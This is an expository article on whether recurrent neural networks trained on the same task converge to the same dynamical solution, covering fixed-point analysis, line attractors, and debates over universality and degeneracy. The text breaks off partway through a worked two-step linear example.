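# Do recurrent networks trained on the same task find the same dynamical solution?

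## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and five ways two of them can be alike

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It keeps a running record of its inputs in a hidden state, a vector with one number for each unit in the network. At each step, the network computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the current input. Engineers use RNNs for text and other sequential data. Neuroscientists train them on the tasks they give animals, then treat the trained network as a model of the brain circuit that supports the same task.

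Training specifies what a network must output but not how it produces that output, as Sussillo and Barak observed in *Opening the Black Box* (2012). Two networks that start from different random weights may therefore learn the same task equally well but perform it in different ways. Research groups have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether this happens, partly because "the same way" can mean several things. We can distinguish these meanings using terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose present state determines what they do next.

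### The update rule and its training

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, define an RNN by its update rule,

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where hₜ is the hidden state at step t, xₜ is the input at that step and F is some nonlinear function. The output is a linear readout: a weighted sum of the unit activities, usually with a constant added. In the plain or "vanilla" RNN, F has the form tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b). The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, through which the units act on one another, U holds the input weights, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Gated architectures such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) put more machinery inside F, to control how much of the old state survives a step, but the same general rule covers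 them.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe a typical training procedure in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They drew the initial weights at random from a narrow range around zero, ran the network on example trials and measured the squared difference between its output and the correct output. They then used backpropagation through time, which unrolls the network over all the steps of a trial, to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the error. Gradient descent moved every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeated until the error fell below a threshold. Each run starts from a different random draw, and nothing in the procedure forces two runs to end at the same weights.

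### Fixed points, slow points and the linear picture around them

When the input is constant, F sends each hidden state to exactly one next state. We can picture these updates as a flow through a space with one dimension for each unit in the network. Fixed points, the states that F leaves unchanged, help us describe the flow. A fixed point is stable if nearby states return to it. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others.

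Simulation alone will not find all of these. A network left to run settles into stable points, and running the dynamics backwards leads to points that repel in every direction, but neither procedure finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimisation. For a network that moves in discrete steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖².

The expression between the bars is the change in the state over one step, so q is zero exactly at fixed points. (Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where the expression is a velocity and q has the form of a kinetic energy.) With the weights frozen, an optimiser adjusts an initial hidden state until q stops falling. Because q has many minima, Sussillo and Barak repeated the search from many states sampled along the network's trajectories. The search therefore covers the regions the network visits, but could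 miss fixed points far from them.

Some searches end at points where q is tiny but not zero, which Sussillo and Barak call slow points. One of their networks, with 100 units, learned to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers. The search found only two true fixed points, but it also found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. The network stored the numbers on this sheet, so counting only exact fixed points would have missed the memory. Simulations of 1,000 seconds revealed drift along the sheet, but a trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the drift was too slow to matter for the task.

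Close to a fixed point h* the function F is almost linear. Writing δₜ for the displacement hₜ − h*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, use the approximation

δₜ ≈ J δₜ₋₁ + K Δxₜ,

where Δxₜ is the departure of the input from its constant value. J, the recurrent Jacobian, is the table of derivatives of each unit's next value with respect to each unit's present value. K, the input Jacobian, is the corresponding table for the inputs. The eigenvectors of J are the directions along which a small displacement keeps its direction from step to step, and each eigenvalue is the factor by which that displacement grows or shrinks. If every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, all displacements die out and the point is stable. Eigenvalues on both sides of 1 make a saddle. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate,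 with an angle per step that gives the frequency of the oscillation.

When an eigenvalue is exactly 1, the displacement neither grows nor decays. A line attractor is a line of fixed points, each with an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and smaller ones in all other directions. The simplest example is a single linear unit, hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, with a = 1. Every state is then a fixed point, and the unit sums its inputs indefinitely. If a = 0.999, the only fixed point is zero, but the unit still holds 97 per cent of an input after 30 steps, so the two cases are hard to tell apart on a short trial. Larger networks also learn line attractors. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained a GRU to judge whether restaurant and shop reviews were favourable, and its position along an approximate line attractor stored its judgement of the review so far. Words such as "awesome" or "awful" moved the state one way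 or the other.

### A memory of one bit in one unit

The whole method can be checked by hand on a network with a single unit. Take the rule hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) and set the input to zero. The fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0, +0.9575 and −0.9575. In one dimension the Jacobian is the slope of the function, which at a fixed point equals 2(1 − h²). At zero the slope is 2, so a small deviation doubles at each step and the point is unstable. At ±0.9575 the slope is 0.17, so a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step and both points are stable. The unit stays near whichever stable point it starts near, so it stores one bit.

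Now suppose the state sits at +0.9575 and a pulse of −3 arrives for one step. The sum inside tanh becomes 1.915 − 3 = −1.085, and the state jumps to −0.795. With the input back at zero, the next states are −0.920, −0.951 and −0.956, approaching −0.9575, so the bit has flipped. A pulse of −1 would have lowered the state only to 0.72, which is still above zero, and the state would have climbed back. The unstable point at zero thus affects the computation even though the state never rests there. It separates the two memories, and only a pulse larger than 1.915 in magnitude carries the state across it. If the recurrent weight falls from 2 to 1 or below, the outer fixed points merge with the one at zero and the network can no longer store the bit. Such a change, in which fixed points appear, vanish or change their stability as a weight varies, is called a bifurcation.

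### The standard tasks

In the flip-flop task, each of several input channels occasionally carries a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the others. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on three channels, which give eight combinations of signs to store. They searched for fixed points from 600 states and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. When they gradually raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the other memory, much as the single unit does at zero.

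In sine-wave generation, a constant input specifies a frequency, and the network must output a sine wave of that frequency. As it does so, the hidden state travels around a closed loop. Sussillo and Barak used 51 frequencies and found a fixed point inside the loop for each, with two unstable directions whose complex eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency. A linear approximation around the fixed points might well have failed to predict the frequency, because the trajectories run far from those points.

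In context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that indicates which to add up and which to ignore. Maheswaranathan and colleagues took the task from a 2013 study of prefrontal cortex by Mante, Sussillo, Shenoy and Newsome. In their version, a trial lasts 30 steps and the output must follow the running total of the cued stream. The network needs something like a line attractor to keep that total and a further mechanism to ignore the other stream, and networks may differ in that further mechanism.

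The usual reference here for delayed discrimination and interval reproduction is Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*. In delayed discrimination, two pulses of different heights arrive 5 to 24 steps apart and the network must report which was higher, so it has to remember the height of the first pulse through a gap of unpredictable length. In interval reproduction, a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network must emit its own pulse the same interval after "Set". This task depends on timing, so a list of resting states describes it poorly.

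### Five levels at which two networks may agree

What counts as a solution is less obvious than it looks. Turner and colleagues go back to Aristotle's four causes and liken them to a network's architecture, its dynamics, the optimisation that produced it and the task it solves. They settle on what an experimenter could measure, namely the activity during the task and the responses to unexpected inputs. Huang and colleagues compare networks in behaviour, dynamics and weights. The disagreements in this literature mostly concern dynamics, and to follow them one has to divide that level further, which gives five:

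1. Behaviour: the two networks give the same outputs to the same inputs, whether only within the range used in training or also outside it.
2. Representational geometry: their hidden states form the same shape in activity space, once a linear transformation has aligned the two shapes as well as it can.
3. Fixed-point topology: they have the same number of fixed points, with the same stability and the same routes from one to another, whatever the distances and angles.
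4. Mechanism: inputs and recurrent connections produce the output by the same causal route.
5. Weights: their connection matrices are the same, up to a renumbering of the units.

The renumbering clause is necessary because unit labels are arbitrary. Swapping units 7 and 12, along with all their connections, moves every entry in their rows and columns of the weight matrix but doesn't change the computation. Huang and colleagues therefore search for the ordering that brings two weight matrices closest together before they measure the difference.

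Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights, including input and readout weights, agree at every other level. Almost no other agreement at one level guarantees agreement at another. For example, suppose we change the recurrent weight of the one-unit memory from 2 to 3. The new network has fixed points at 0 and ±0.995, with the same stabilities as the original's, so the two networks share a topology despite their different weights. A pulse of size 4 flips both networks, but a pulse of size 2.5 flips only the original, because the new network's threshold is nearly 3. If the training trials contained only pulses of size 4, both networks would have perfect scores and the same arrangement of fixed points, but would still respond differently to some weaker pulses.

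Networks that behave alike can still differ in topology. Turner and colleagues show two networks that perform delayed discrimination well on the training trials. One holds the height of the earlier pulse at slow points, with a different point for each height. In the other, the state moves around a limit cycle that depends on the height during the gap, and the network performs well even though the later pulse may arrive at any point on the cycle. Its oscillations appear in the output only when the pulses are larger and the gaps longer than in training.

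Two networks can also have the same topology but different geometry. A bend in activity space that no linear transformation can undo changes the geometry but preserves every fixed point and every route. In the 2019 survey by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, geometry varied with the architecture far more than topology did. Networks can also differ in topology when their recorded states have the same geometry. Suppose the states of two networks trace the same arc during a trial, but afterward one network stays at the end of the arc while the other continues around a full circle. Comparing the recorded states will show no difference, although one network has a stable fixed point and the other a limit cycle.

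The hardest difference to see is between networks that share a topology but differ in mechanism. Take a linear network of two units that must add up pulses in one context and ignore them in another, and let the activity of unit A hold the total. Each pulse arrives as the vector (1, 1), one for A and one for B. In the adding context, unit B loses half its activity at each step and has no influence on A, so the state runs (1, 1), (1, 0.5), (1, 0.25), and the total stays at 1. To ignore the pulse, the network can change its input so that the pulse arrives as (0, 1) and never reaches A. It can also keep the input and change the recurrent connections so that half of B's activity is subtracted from A at each step. Then the state runs (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25), and the total returns to zero. Both versions have the same line of fixed points, the same eigenvalues (1 and 0.5) and the same final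 output. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, a study of how evidence accumulates along a line attractor, gives the general rule that a pulse pushing the state along a vector i has the lasting effect s·i, where the selection vector s depends on the recurrent dynamics. A network can make that product zero by changing either i or s, and we can't tell which it changed from the fixed points.

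Recordings of activity may not reveal it either. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to neural responses recorded while monkeys integrated evidence according to context. A model whose recurrent dynamics changed with context fitted the responses as well as one whose inputs changed.

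Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show how such ambiguity arises in one of the simplest memory tasks. A linear network receives a single pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ; the output at other times is free. One solution uses a single persistent direction of activity, aligned with the readout, in which the pulse barely decays. Another passes the pulse down a chain of directions and amplifies it on the way, so that it reaches the readout at about the right moment and then fades. Provided the persistent direction decays at all, each network has exactly one fixed point, which is stable and lies at zero. Counting fixed points alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two networks; only the slow points along the persistent direction do. Moreover, in the chain-like solutions, most of the variance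 in activity lies in a few directions, but the directions with the greatest causal influence on the output are different ones, with little variance. The sentiment network of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo showed a similar effect. Words such as "not" pushed its state off the line attractor for five to ten steps and so changed the effect of the words that followed, but this excursion was invisible in the two directions of greatest variance, which are the ones normally plotted.

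### "Universality" and "degeneracy"

Writers who stress agreement between trained networks call it universality, a term from statistical physics. Maheswaranathan and colleagues explain the analogy with water and a ferromagnet, which have almost nothing in common as materials but have identical critical exponents at certain phase transitions. These exponents describe how a material's properties change as the transition approaches. Physicists place both materials in one universality class and can calculate the exponents from the simplest member of that class, the Ising model. If RNNs fell into such classes, researchers could study the simplest network in each class and learn what holds for all the others. This is for now a hope. Theory supports universality in physics, but the evidence Maheswaranathan and colleagues give for RNNs is a numerical survey.

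Researchers who stress the differences between networks use the term "degeneracy", which comes from biology and is not derogatory there. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The classical example is the genetic code, in which several codons stand for one amino acid. *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, a commentary on the idea, credits Edelman with extending it from the immune system to biology at large. Redundancy, by contrast, is repetition of the same structure. A review of the immune system, *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, calls a boat with two engines redundant and one with sails and oars degenerate.

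The closest case in neuroscience to trained networks is a simulation by Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. They built a three-cell model of the circuit that generates the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts in the stomatogastric ganglion of crustaceans. They ran it with every combination of a few strengths for each of seven synapses and a few versions of each cell, which made 20,250,000 circuits. Of these, 452,516 produced a rhythm that matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all fifteen features measured. Every combination of cells occurred among the successful circuits, and most synapses ranged over the full span of strengths, but one synapse was tightly constrained, exceeding a low value in only 0.1 per cent of them.

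For trained RNNs, as for the lobsters, degeneracy usually describes a population: separate networks reach the same performance by different routes, rather than one network having several routes available. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses the term this way for networks that developed different internal structures under the same task and loss function. Universality and degeneracy can therefore coexist, since a population of networks can be universal in its fixed-point topology and degenerate in its weights. A claim of either needs to specify the level it applies to.

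None of this was pressing while researchers studied one network at a time. Sussillo and Barak analysed a single network for each of their main tasks, which was enough to show that the method worked. Later studies treated such an analysis as an explanation of how a task is done, and matched the activity of trained RNNs to recordings from animals. According to Huang and colleagues, this practice relied on the implicit assumption that networks trained on the same task would converge to similar solutions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that the assumption matters for interpreting these matches. If the task alone determines some property of the dynamics, we should expect that property in any network or brain circuit that solves the task, so a match is little evidence of how the brain is built. If the property varies with the architecture, a match can help rule architectures out.

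## The case that the task fixes the arrangement of fixed points

If the task alone determines a property of a trained network, that property should stay the same when the architecture, the number of units, or the random starting weights change. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested this in 2019. Earlier studies had analyzed vanilla RNNs on similar tasks, but according to their 2019 paper, nobody had systematically surveyed how the dynamics vary across commonly used architectures. Fixed-point topology was the most consistent property across the networks they surveyed.

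### 2,880 networks for each task

They trained four architectures: the vanilla RNN, the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate RNN (UGRNN), a simpler gated network in which one gate per unit controls how much of the old state to keep. The activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input, was either tanh or the rectified linear function (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 units, and training penalised large weights at one of four strengths, from 0.00001 to 0.01. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations with 30 random seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task.

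A badly tuned network might look unusual only because it had not learned properly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore searched for a good learning rate schedule and a good limit on gradient size separately for each of the 96 configurations before training the 30 seeds. LSTMs with ReLU still did not train effectively on sine-wave generation, and leaving them out removes 360 networks from that task. All the networks they analysed reached low error.

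The tasks were the three-channel flip-flop, sine-wave generation and context-dependent integration. A flip-flop trial lasted 100 steps with a 5 per cent chance of a pulse at each step, so the time a network had to hold a memory varied unpredictably.

They compared the trained networks' representational geometry and their topology. In all three tasks, the networks fell into groups by architecture and by activation function when compared on geometry. They needed a different kind of comparison for topology.

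### Turning fixed points into a graph

The procedure starts by finding each network's fixed points, including slow points. The search sets pulses and noisy input streams to zero but keeps the inputs that define the condition, such as the commanded frequency or the context cue.

For the flip-flop networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues then placed the hidden state a small distance from a fixed point, let the network run and noted which fixed point it reached. They ran this 100 times for every fixed point and used the share of runs ending at each destination to estimate the probability of moving there. These probabilities label the arrows of a directed graph whose nodes are the fixed points. Each stable point had a single arrow, which led back to itself. Every unstable point had at least two arrows, which led to nearby stable points.

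Comparing two graphs requires matching their nodes, which is generally hard. Maheswaranathan and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting each network's fixed points according to the readout's output at each one. They could then compute the Euclidean distance between two tables of probabilities, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries. Because the tables had to be the same size, they discarded every network that did not have the most common number of fixed points, which removed fewer than 10 per cent.

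We can build such a graph by hand from three independent copies of the one-unit memory, one copy for each channel. Each unit has two stable points and an unstable one at zero. A fixed point of the whole network is any combination of these, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Each unit that sits at zero contributes one unstable direction. In the three-dimensional space of the units, the 27 points lie on a cube:

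| Units at zero | Position on the cube | Number of points | Unstable directions | Destinations after a small displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | corners | 8 | 0 | the same corner |
| 1 | midpoints of edges | 12 | 1 | 2 corners, probability 1/2 each |
| 2 | centres of faces | 6 | 2 | 4 corners, probability 1/4 each |
| 3 | centre of the cube | 1 | 3 | 8 corners, probability 1/8 each |

Two graphs made from this same network with fresh random displacements would typically be about 0.5 apart, because 100 runs only estimate the probabilities. If one edge saddle led to two entirely different corners, the distance would rise to about 1.1. The measure can therefore detect a single rerouted saddle, but stretching, bending or turning the cube does not change the distance.

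The trained flip-flop networks closely resembled this one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues show a representative network with eight stable points, one per combination of outputs, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. To view all the networks at once, they used multidimensional scaling, which places each network as a dot on a flat map so that the distances between dots match the measured distances as closely as possible. The groups that were separate on the map of geometry were far less distinct on the map of graphs, and they concluded that all the architectures converge to very similar solutions.

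A vanilla RNN passes its state through one weight matrix and one nonlinearity. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step and regulates them with several gates. Nothing in either design resembles three separate switches, yet gradient descent gives both networks the fixed points of three switches.

### How much of the cube the task invites

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a flip-flop network must be able to hold any of eight outputs for an unpredictable time, and the most direct way to do so is to have eight stable fixed points. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018) hand-designed small networks that solve the task for any number of bits by switching between stable fixed points.

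A network with eight stable points cannot have only those. The basin of a stable point is the set of states that settle there. Each basin is open, meaning that a small enough nudge never takes a state out of it. Separate open sets cannot fill a connected space, so some states must lie on the borders between basins and reach none of the eight points. In the simplest case, a state on a border approaches a saddle on that border.

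The Poincaré–Hopf theorem expresses this as a count. If a continuous flow never leaves a ball-shaped region and its fixed points are all isolated and non-degenerate, the number of fixed points with an even number of unstable directions is exactly one more than the number with an odd number. For a network that moves in discrete steps, the rule holds if only real eigenvalues above 1 are counted as unstable directions. Stable points have zero unstable directions and so count as even, which means that eight of them require at least seven unstable points. The cube satisfies the rule, with 14 even points (8 + 6) and 13 odd ones (12 + 1).

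The task also suggests why there are twelve edge saddles when seven odd points would be enough. Each corner of the cube has three neighbours that differ from it in one bit, which gives twelve neighbouring pairs, and a single pulse has to carry the state from one member of a pair to the other. If we raise the size of that pulse gradually from zero, at some size the state should land on the border between the old memory and the new one. Suppose each of the twelve borders has one saddle with a single unstable direction. The network then needs at least five more even points, which brings the minimum to 25 fixed points, against 27 in the cube. Given eight resting states and direct transitions between neighbours, the architecture determines little of the arrangement.

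Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network, trained with a different algorithm called FORCE, had the eight memories, but not all of its other fixed points fit the cube. It had 16 saddles with one unstable direction instead of 12, because some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak called the extra saddles "redundant" and remarked that networks designed to store eight patterns do not have them. The network also had two points with four unstable directions, which the cube does not have.

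The same count shows that a search can miss fixed points. Of the 26 points that Sussillo and Barak found, ten have an even number of unstable directions and 16 an odd number. The difference should be +1, but it is −6, so the search missed at least seven points unless some of the points are degenerate. This did not affect their account of how the network switches between memories. It matters more for the 2019 survey, which discarded networks based on their number of fixed points, because an unusual number may reflect either an unusual topology or an incomplete search.

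### The sine-wave and integration tasks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to generate sine waves and found the same arrangement that Sussillo and Barak had found in a single network. For each commanded frequency, there was one mildly unstable fixed point inside the loop traced by the network's state. The networks did not group by architecture or activation function in maps of their fixed-point topology.

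With one fixed point per frequency, however, the topology could not vary much. The counting rule implies that a network confined to a bounded region has at least one fixed point under any constant input, and that if it has only one, that point has an even number of unstable directions. Two is the smallest even number that lets the state leave the point and circle around it, so the networks had learned the simplest arrangement that could perform the task.

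The eigenvalues are more informative. The task does not require the frequency of the linear approximation to match the commanded frequency, but the two agreed well across architectures. The small discrepancies that remained differed systematically between architectures. Maheswaranathan and colleagues take this to suggest that architectures differ in how much they rely on the higher-order terms of the update rule, which a linear approximation leaves out.

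Context-dependent integration gave the least tidy result. All the architectures and both activation functions produced an approximate line attractor. Since the state hardly moves from one point to another along such a line, transition probabilities would be of little use, and the authors instead drew edges between fixed points that were nearest neighbours. Distances between these graphs grouped the networks by activation function, but not strongly by architecture. The topology was therefore affected by the choice between tanh and ReLU, which has nothing to do with the task.

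The architectures differed too, in the dynamics around the fixed points. The recurrent Jacobian J can be split into modes, each with an eigenvalue λ, a left eigenvector ℓ and a right eigenvector r. If a brief input displaces the state by a vector i, then n steps later the linear approximation gives a displacement of

Σ λⁿ (ℓ·i) r,

summed over the modes. The product ℓ·i measures how much of the input enters a mode, λⁿ how much of it remains after n steps, and r the direction in which it appears. Over a 30-step trial, a mode with λ = 0.99 keeps 74 per cent of its share and one with λ = 0.9 only 4 per cent.

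The vanilla RNNs integrated with a single mode whose eigenvalue was 1, as Mante and colleagues had found in 2013. The gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1. To find out how many modes mattered, Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed them one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and recalculated the response to an input of size one. One mode was enough to reproduce the vanilla networks' response, but the gated networks' response was spread over more modes.

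The update rules may explain this. A UGRNN computes its next state as g·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − g)·c, where g is the gate and c is a newly computed candidate state. When g is close to 1, every unit keeps nearly all of its previous value, and J is close to the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. A gated network can therefore get slow directions just by keeping g close to 1, whereas a vanilla network has to construct each one through its recurrent weights.

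Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the networks as using essentially one integration strategy with different numbers of modes. This fairly describes how the networks add up the cued stream, but it is more doubtful as a claim about topology. A line of fixed points has one direction in which displacements persist, while a network with several such directions is closer to having a sheet. The two are hard to distinguish on a 30-step trial. The eigenvalue analysis also covered only one context and only the response to the relevant input. It did not compare how the networks ignore the other stream, which is the part of the task that depends on context.

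### "Often appears universal" and "hints of universality"

The paper's claims are more cautious than its reputation suggests. According to the abstract, the fixed-point structure, along with the linearised dynamics around it, "often appears universal across all architectures". The discussion section describes "hints of universality" and explains that topology varied far less across networks than representations did. Both statements fit the results. The abstract refers to architectures, so the grouping by activation function does not contradict it, but a reader who remembers only the word "universal" will not expect that grouping.

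Over 90 per cent of the networks had the same number of fixed points, which is evidence for universality and perhaps the simplest evidence in the paper. But the authors discarded the others, and a different number of fixed points is the plainest sign of a different topology. The maps of graphs therefore include only networks that already share the most basic feature. The authors call requiring the same number of fixed points the one major limitation of their fixed-point analysis.

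It is also unclear what "less variation" means, because graph distances and linear alignment scores have different units and their values can't be compared directly. We can instead use the maps to compare how strongly the networks group by architecture or activation function. That evidence is good for the flip-flop and sine tasks and mixed for integration. The survey also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum as the general training method for every network, so it cannot separate the influence of the task from that of the training method. All three tasks are simple, so the survey may understate the agreement if, as some argue, harder tasks leave fewer solutions.

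### Recurring motifs in networks that learn fifteen tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined the parts of tasks rather than whole tasks. They trained single networks on 15 tasks adapted from a set that Yang and colleagues published in 2019. In one, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle, stores it through a delay and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. Other tasks require it to choose the stronger of two stimuli, or to determine whether two directions fall in the same half of the circle. A rule input specifies the task.

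Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each period of a trial (context, stimulus, memory, response), so each period has its own set of fixed points. A network trained on MemoryPro alone had a ring of approximate fixed points in the memory period, with one position for each direction to be remembered. This ring lay in dimensions of the network's activity that the readout does not use, so the memory did not affect the output. The network also had a ring in the response period, and its position along that ring did affect the output.

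To test whether these were two rings or one, Driscoll and colleagues blended the inputs of the two periods, weighting the memory input by 1 − α and the response input by α. They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found the fixed points at each step. An approximate ring was present throughout and moved smoothly from one position to the other. They treated it as a single structure and introduced the term "dynamical motif" for such dynamics when they recur wherever the network performs a similar computation.

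Networks trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti used the same ring for both tasks after the stimulus period. During that period, the rule input shifted an unstable fixed point, which sent the state toward a different stable point for each task. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared such structures, which suggests that small networks don't share them merely because they lack room for separate ones.

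The 15-task networks reused structure in the same way, across more tasks. They used the same pair of stable points for two tasks that require remembering a category, and a common ring for tasks that require remembering a direction. Silencing a cluster of units that was active in delayed responses harmed performance only on tasks with a delayed response. Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks on some of the tasks, froze all their weights, and then had them learn MemoryAnti by adjusting only the new rule input. Prior training on two tasks, one with an "anti" response and one with a memory delay, worked about as well as training on all the other 14. Networks that had never learned an "anti" task learned MemoryAnti slowly and erratically.

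Universality requires different networks to develop the same motifs. Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks at each of 48 settings, which differed in architecture, activation function, initial weights and other choices. For each network, they measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each task period, then used this to identify which periods relied on similar units. The resulting patterns were more similar between trained networks than between trained and untrained ones. In every setting, largely the same tasks stood apart from the rest, including two that require comparing successive directions for an exact match or an exact opposite.

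This supports a coarser kind of universality than the 2019 graphs do. Across settings, Driscoll and colleagues compared which parts of which tasks share units. They mapped fixed points in example networks but did not include them in this comparison. Two networks could match perfectly on this measure and still store a direction in differently arranged attractors. Driscoll and colleagues report that fixed points consistently persisted as inputs changed and were often shared between tasks, but that their configuration was not consistent.

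In the blending test, a smooth path between two inputs is good evidence of a shared structure, but a break along one path does not prove that the structures are separate, since another path might avoid the break. The threshold on q (half the squared speed) for counting a point as fixed also varied from case to case, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³.

Driscoll and colleagues drew the length of each period from a wider range than Yang and colleagues had, so that the networks could not predict when a period would end. They report that their changes simplified the fixed-point structures. The timing of trials is an easily overlooked part of a task, but it may strongly affect whether a network learns resting states at all. None of the 15 tasks led to limit cycles, which Driscoll and colleagues note are important for computations with precise timing.

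Others have since used the 15 tasks as a reference case. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025), a collection of simulated datasets for testing models of neural activity, includes them because the structures shared between tasks provide a starting point for interpreting the dynamics.

### How the claim has grown

Later restatements of the 2019 result tend to omit its qualifications. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), fixed-point topology "is invariant to the details of the RNN implementation" across many tasks. The 2019 survey covered three tasks, and in one of them the topology varied with the activation function.

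Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) go further in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural network models, writing that the topology "is conserved" across trained networks and that networks trained on one task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions". In dynamical systems theory, equivalence usually means that a continuous deformation carries every trajectory of one system onto a trajectory of the other. The 2019 graphs were not a test of that, and the differing numbers of slow modes in the integration task count against it. There is much better evidence for the survey's more modest claim that trained RNNs use a small repertoire of objects such as point attractors, line attractors and slow manifolds.

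Later flip-flop experiments have mostly agreed with the 2019 result on the number of memories. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) compared a vanilla RNN, two gated RNNs and two neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network computes the velocity of a state in continuous time. Every model that reached low error had eight stable fixed points, one per output. These networks had at most 18 dimensions, while those in the earlier survey had 64 to 256 units, so the eight memories do not depend on a large network. The finding covers only the stable points, so the networks may still differ in the saddles between them.

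*Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports exceptions in a related flip-flop task, where a pulse on one input resets the output to its low level. Some trained networks held the low state at a fixed point, and others held it in a sustained oscillation.

The most direct challenge, from September 2026, concerns the three-bit task. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained tanh networks of 64 units and obtained the familiar eight stable points at the corners of a cube. They then changed the weights in many small steps chosen to leave the outputs almost unaltered. One series of steps produced a network that had lost all eight fixed points but still solved the task with an accuracy above 99.9 per cent, which shows that the task can be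 solved without them.

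## The case that one task admits several kinds of solution

Huang and colleagues had to change a trained network step by step to reach a flip-flop solution without fixed points. On other tasks, ordinary training is enough to produce networks that work in different ways. Turner and colleagues trained hundreds of networks under the same settings, from different random starting weights, and found that the networks fell into qualitatively different types. The researchers began with a network so small that its solutions could be plotted on a map.

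### Two neurons and one deadline

The network has two units with activities x = (x₁, x₂), no input, and a state that changes in continuous time according to

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x).

The state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time T = 10. The error is half the squared distance between the state and the target at that moment, so the state's position at other times doesn't count. Training can adjust only the four entries of W. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 of these networks, drawing each starting weight uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5.

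They describe three of the networks in detail. One settles at a stable fixed point near the target. Another follows a limit cycle that passes near the target. In the third, activity grows, passes through the target at about the right time and then decays to zero. The three networks look alike at T = 10 but behave very differently later.

The plane through these three solutions in the four-dimensional weight space captured 94 per cent of the variance among all the solutions, so a map of the error on that plane represents the whole set fairly well. Some solutions lie along a continuous valley of low error, while others lie in separate low-error regions. The dynamics can change even within the valley, because a bifurcation line crosses it. Gradient descent generally ends in whichever low-error region its starting weights lead to, so the random choice of those weights largely determines the kind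 of solution.

The activation function also affects which solution a network learns. When Turner and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, no network learned a limit cycle. Some instead passed through the target and then diverged. Tanh prevents this divergence by bounding the units' influence on one another.

### The same task in two steps

A linear version in discrete time, xₜ = W xₜ₋₁, shows where the valleys and islands come from. If the network must get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps, the first column of W² must be (0, 1), while the second column is free.

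Applying a 45-degree rotation twice takes (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and then to (0, 1), a 90-degree rotation in total. The negative of the 45-degree rotation has the same square, because the two minus signs cancel, so it also ends at (0, 1), but it passes through (−0.71, −0.71).

Other squares have more roots. Take W² = [[0, −2], [1, 3]], written row by row. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, with eigenvectors (2, −1) and (1, −1), and the starting state is the first eigenvector minus the second. W must therefore multiply the (2, −1) part by either +1 or −1 at each step, and the (1, −1) part by either +√2 or −√2. The two signs are independent, which gives four real matrices:

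| Factor on (2, −1) | Factor on (1, −1) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
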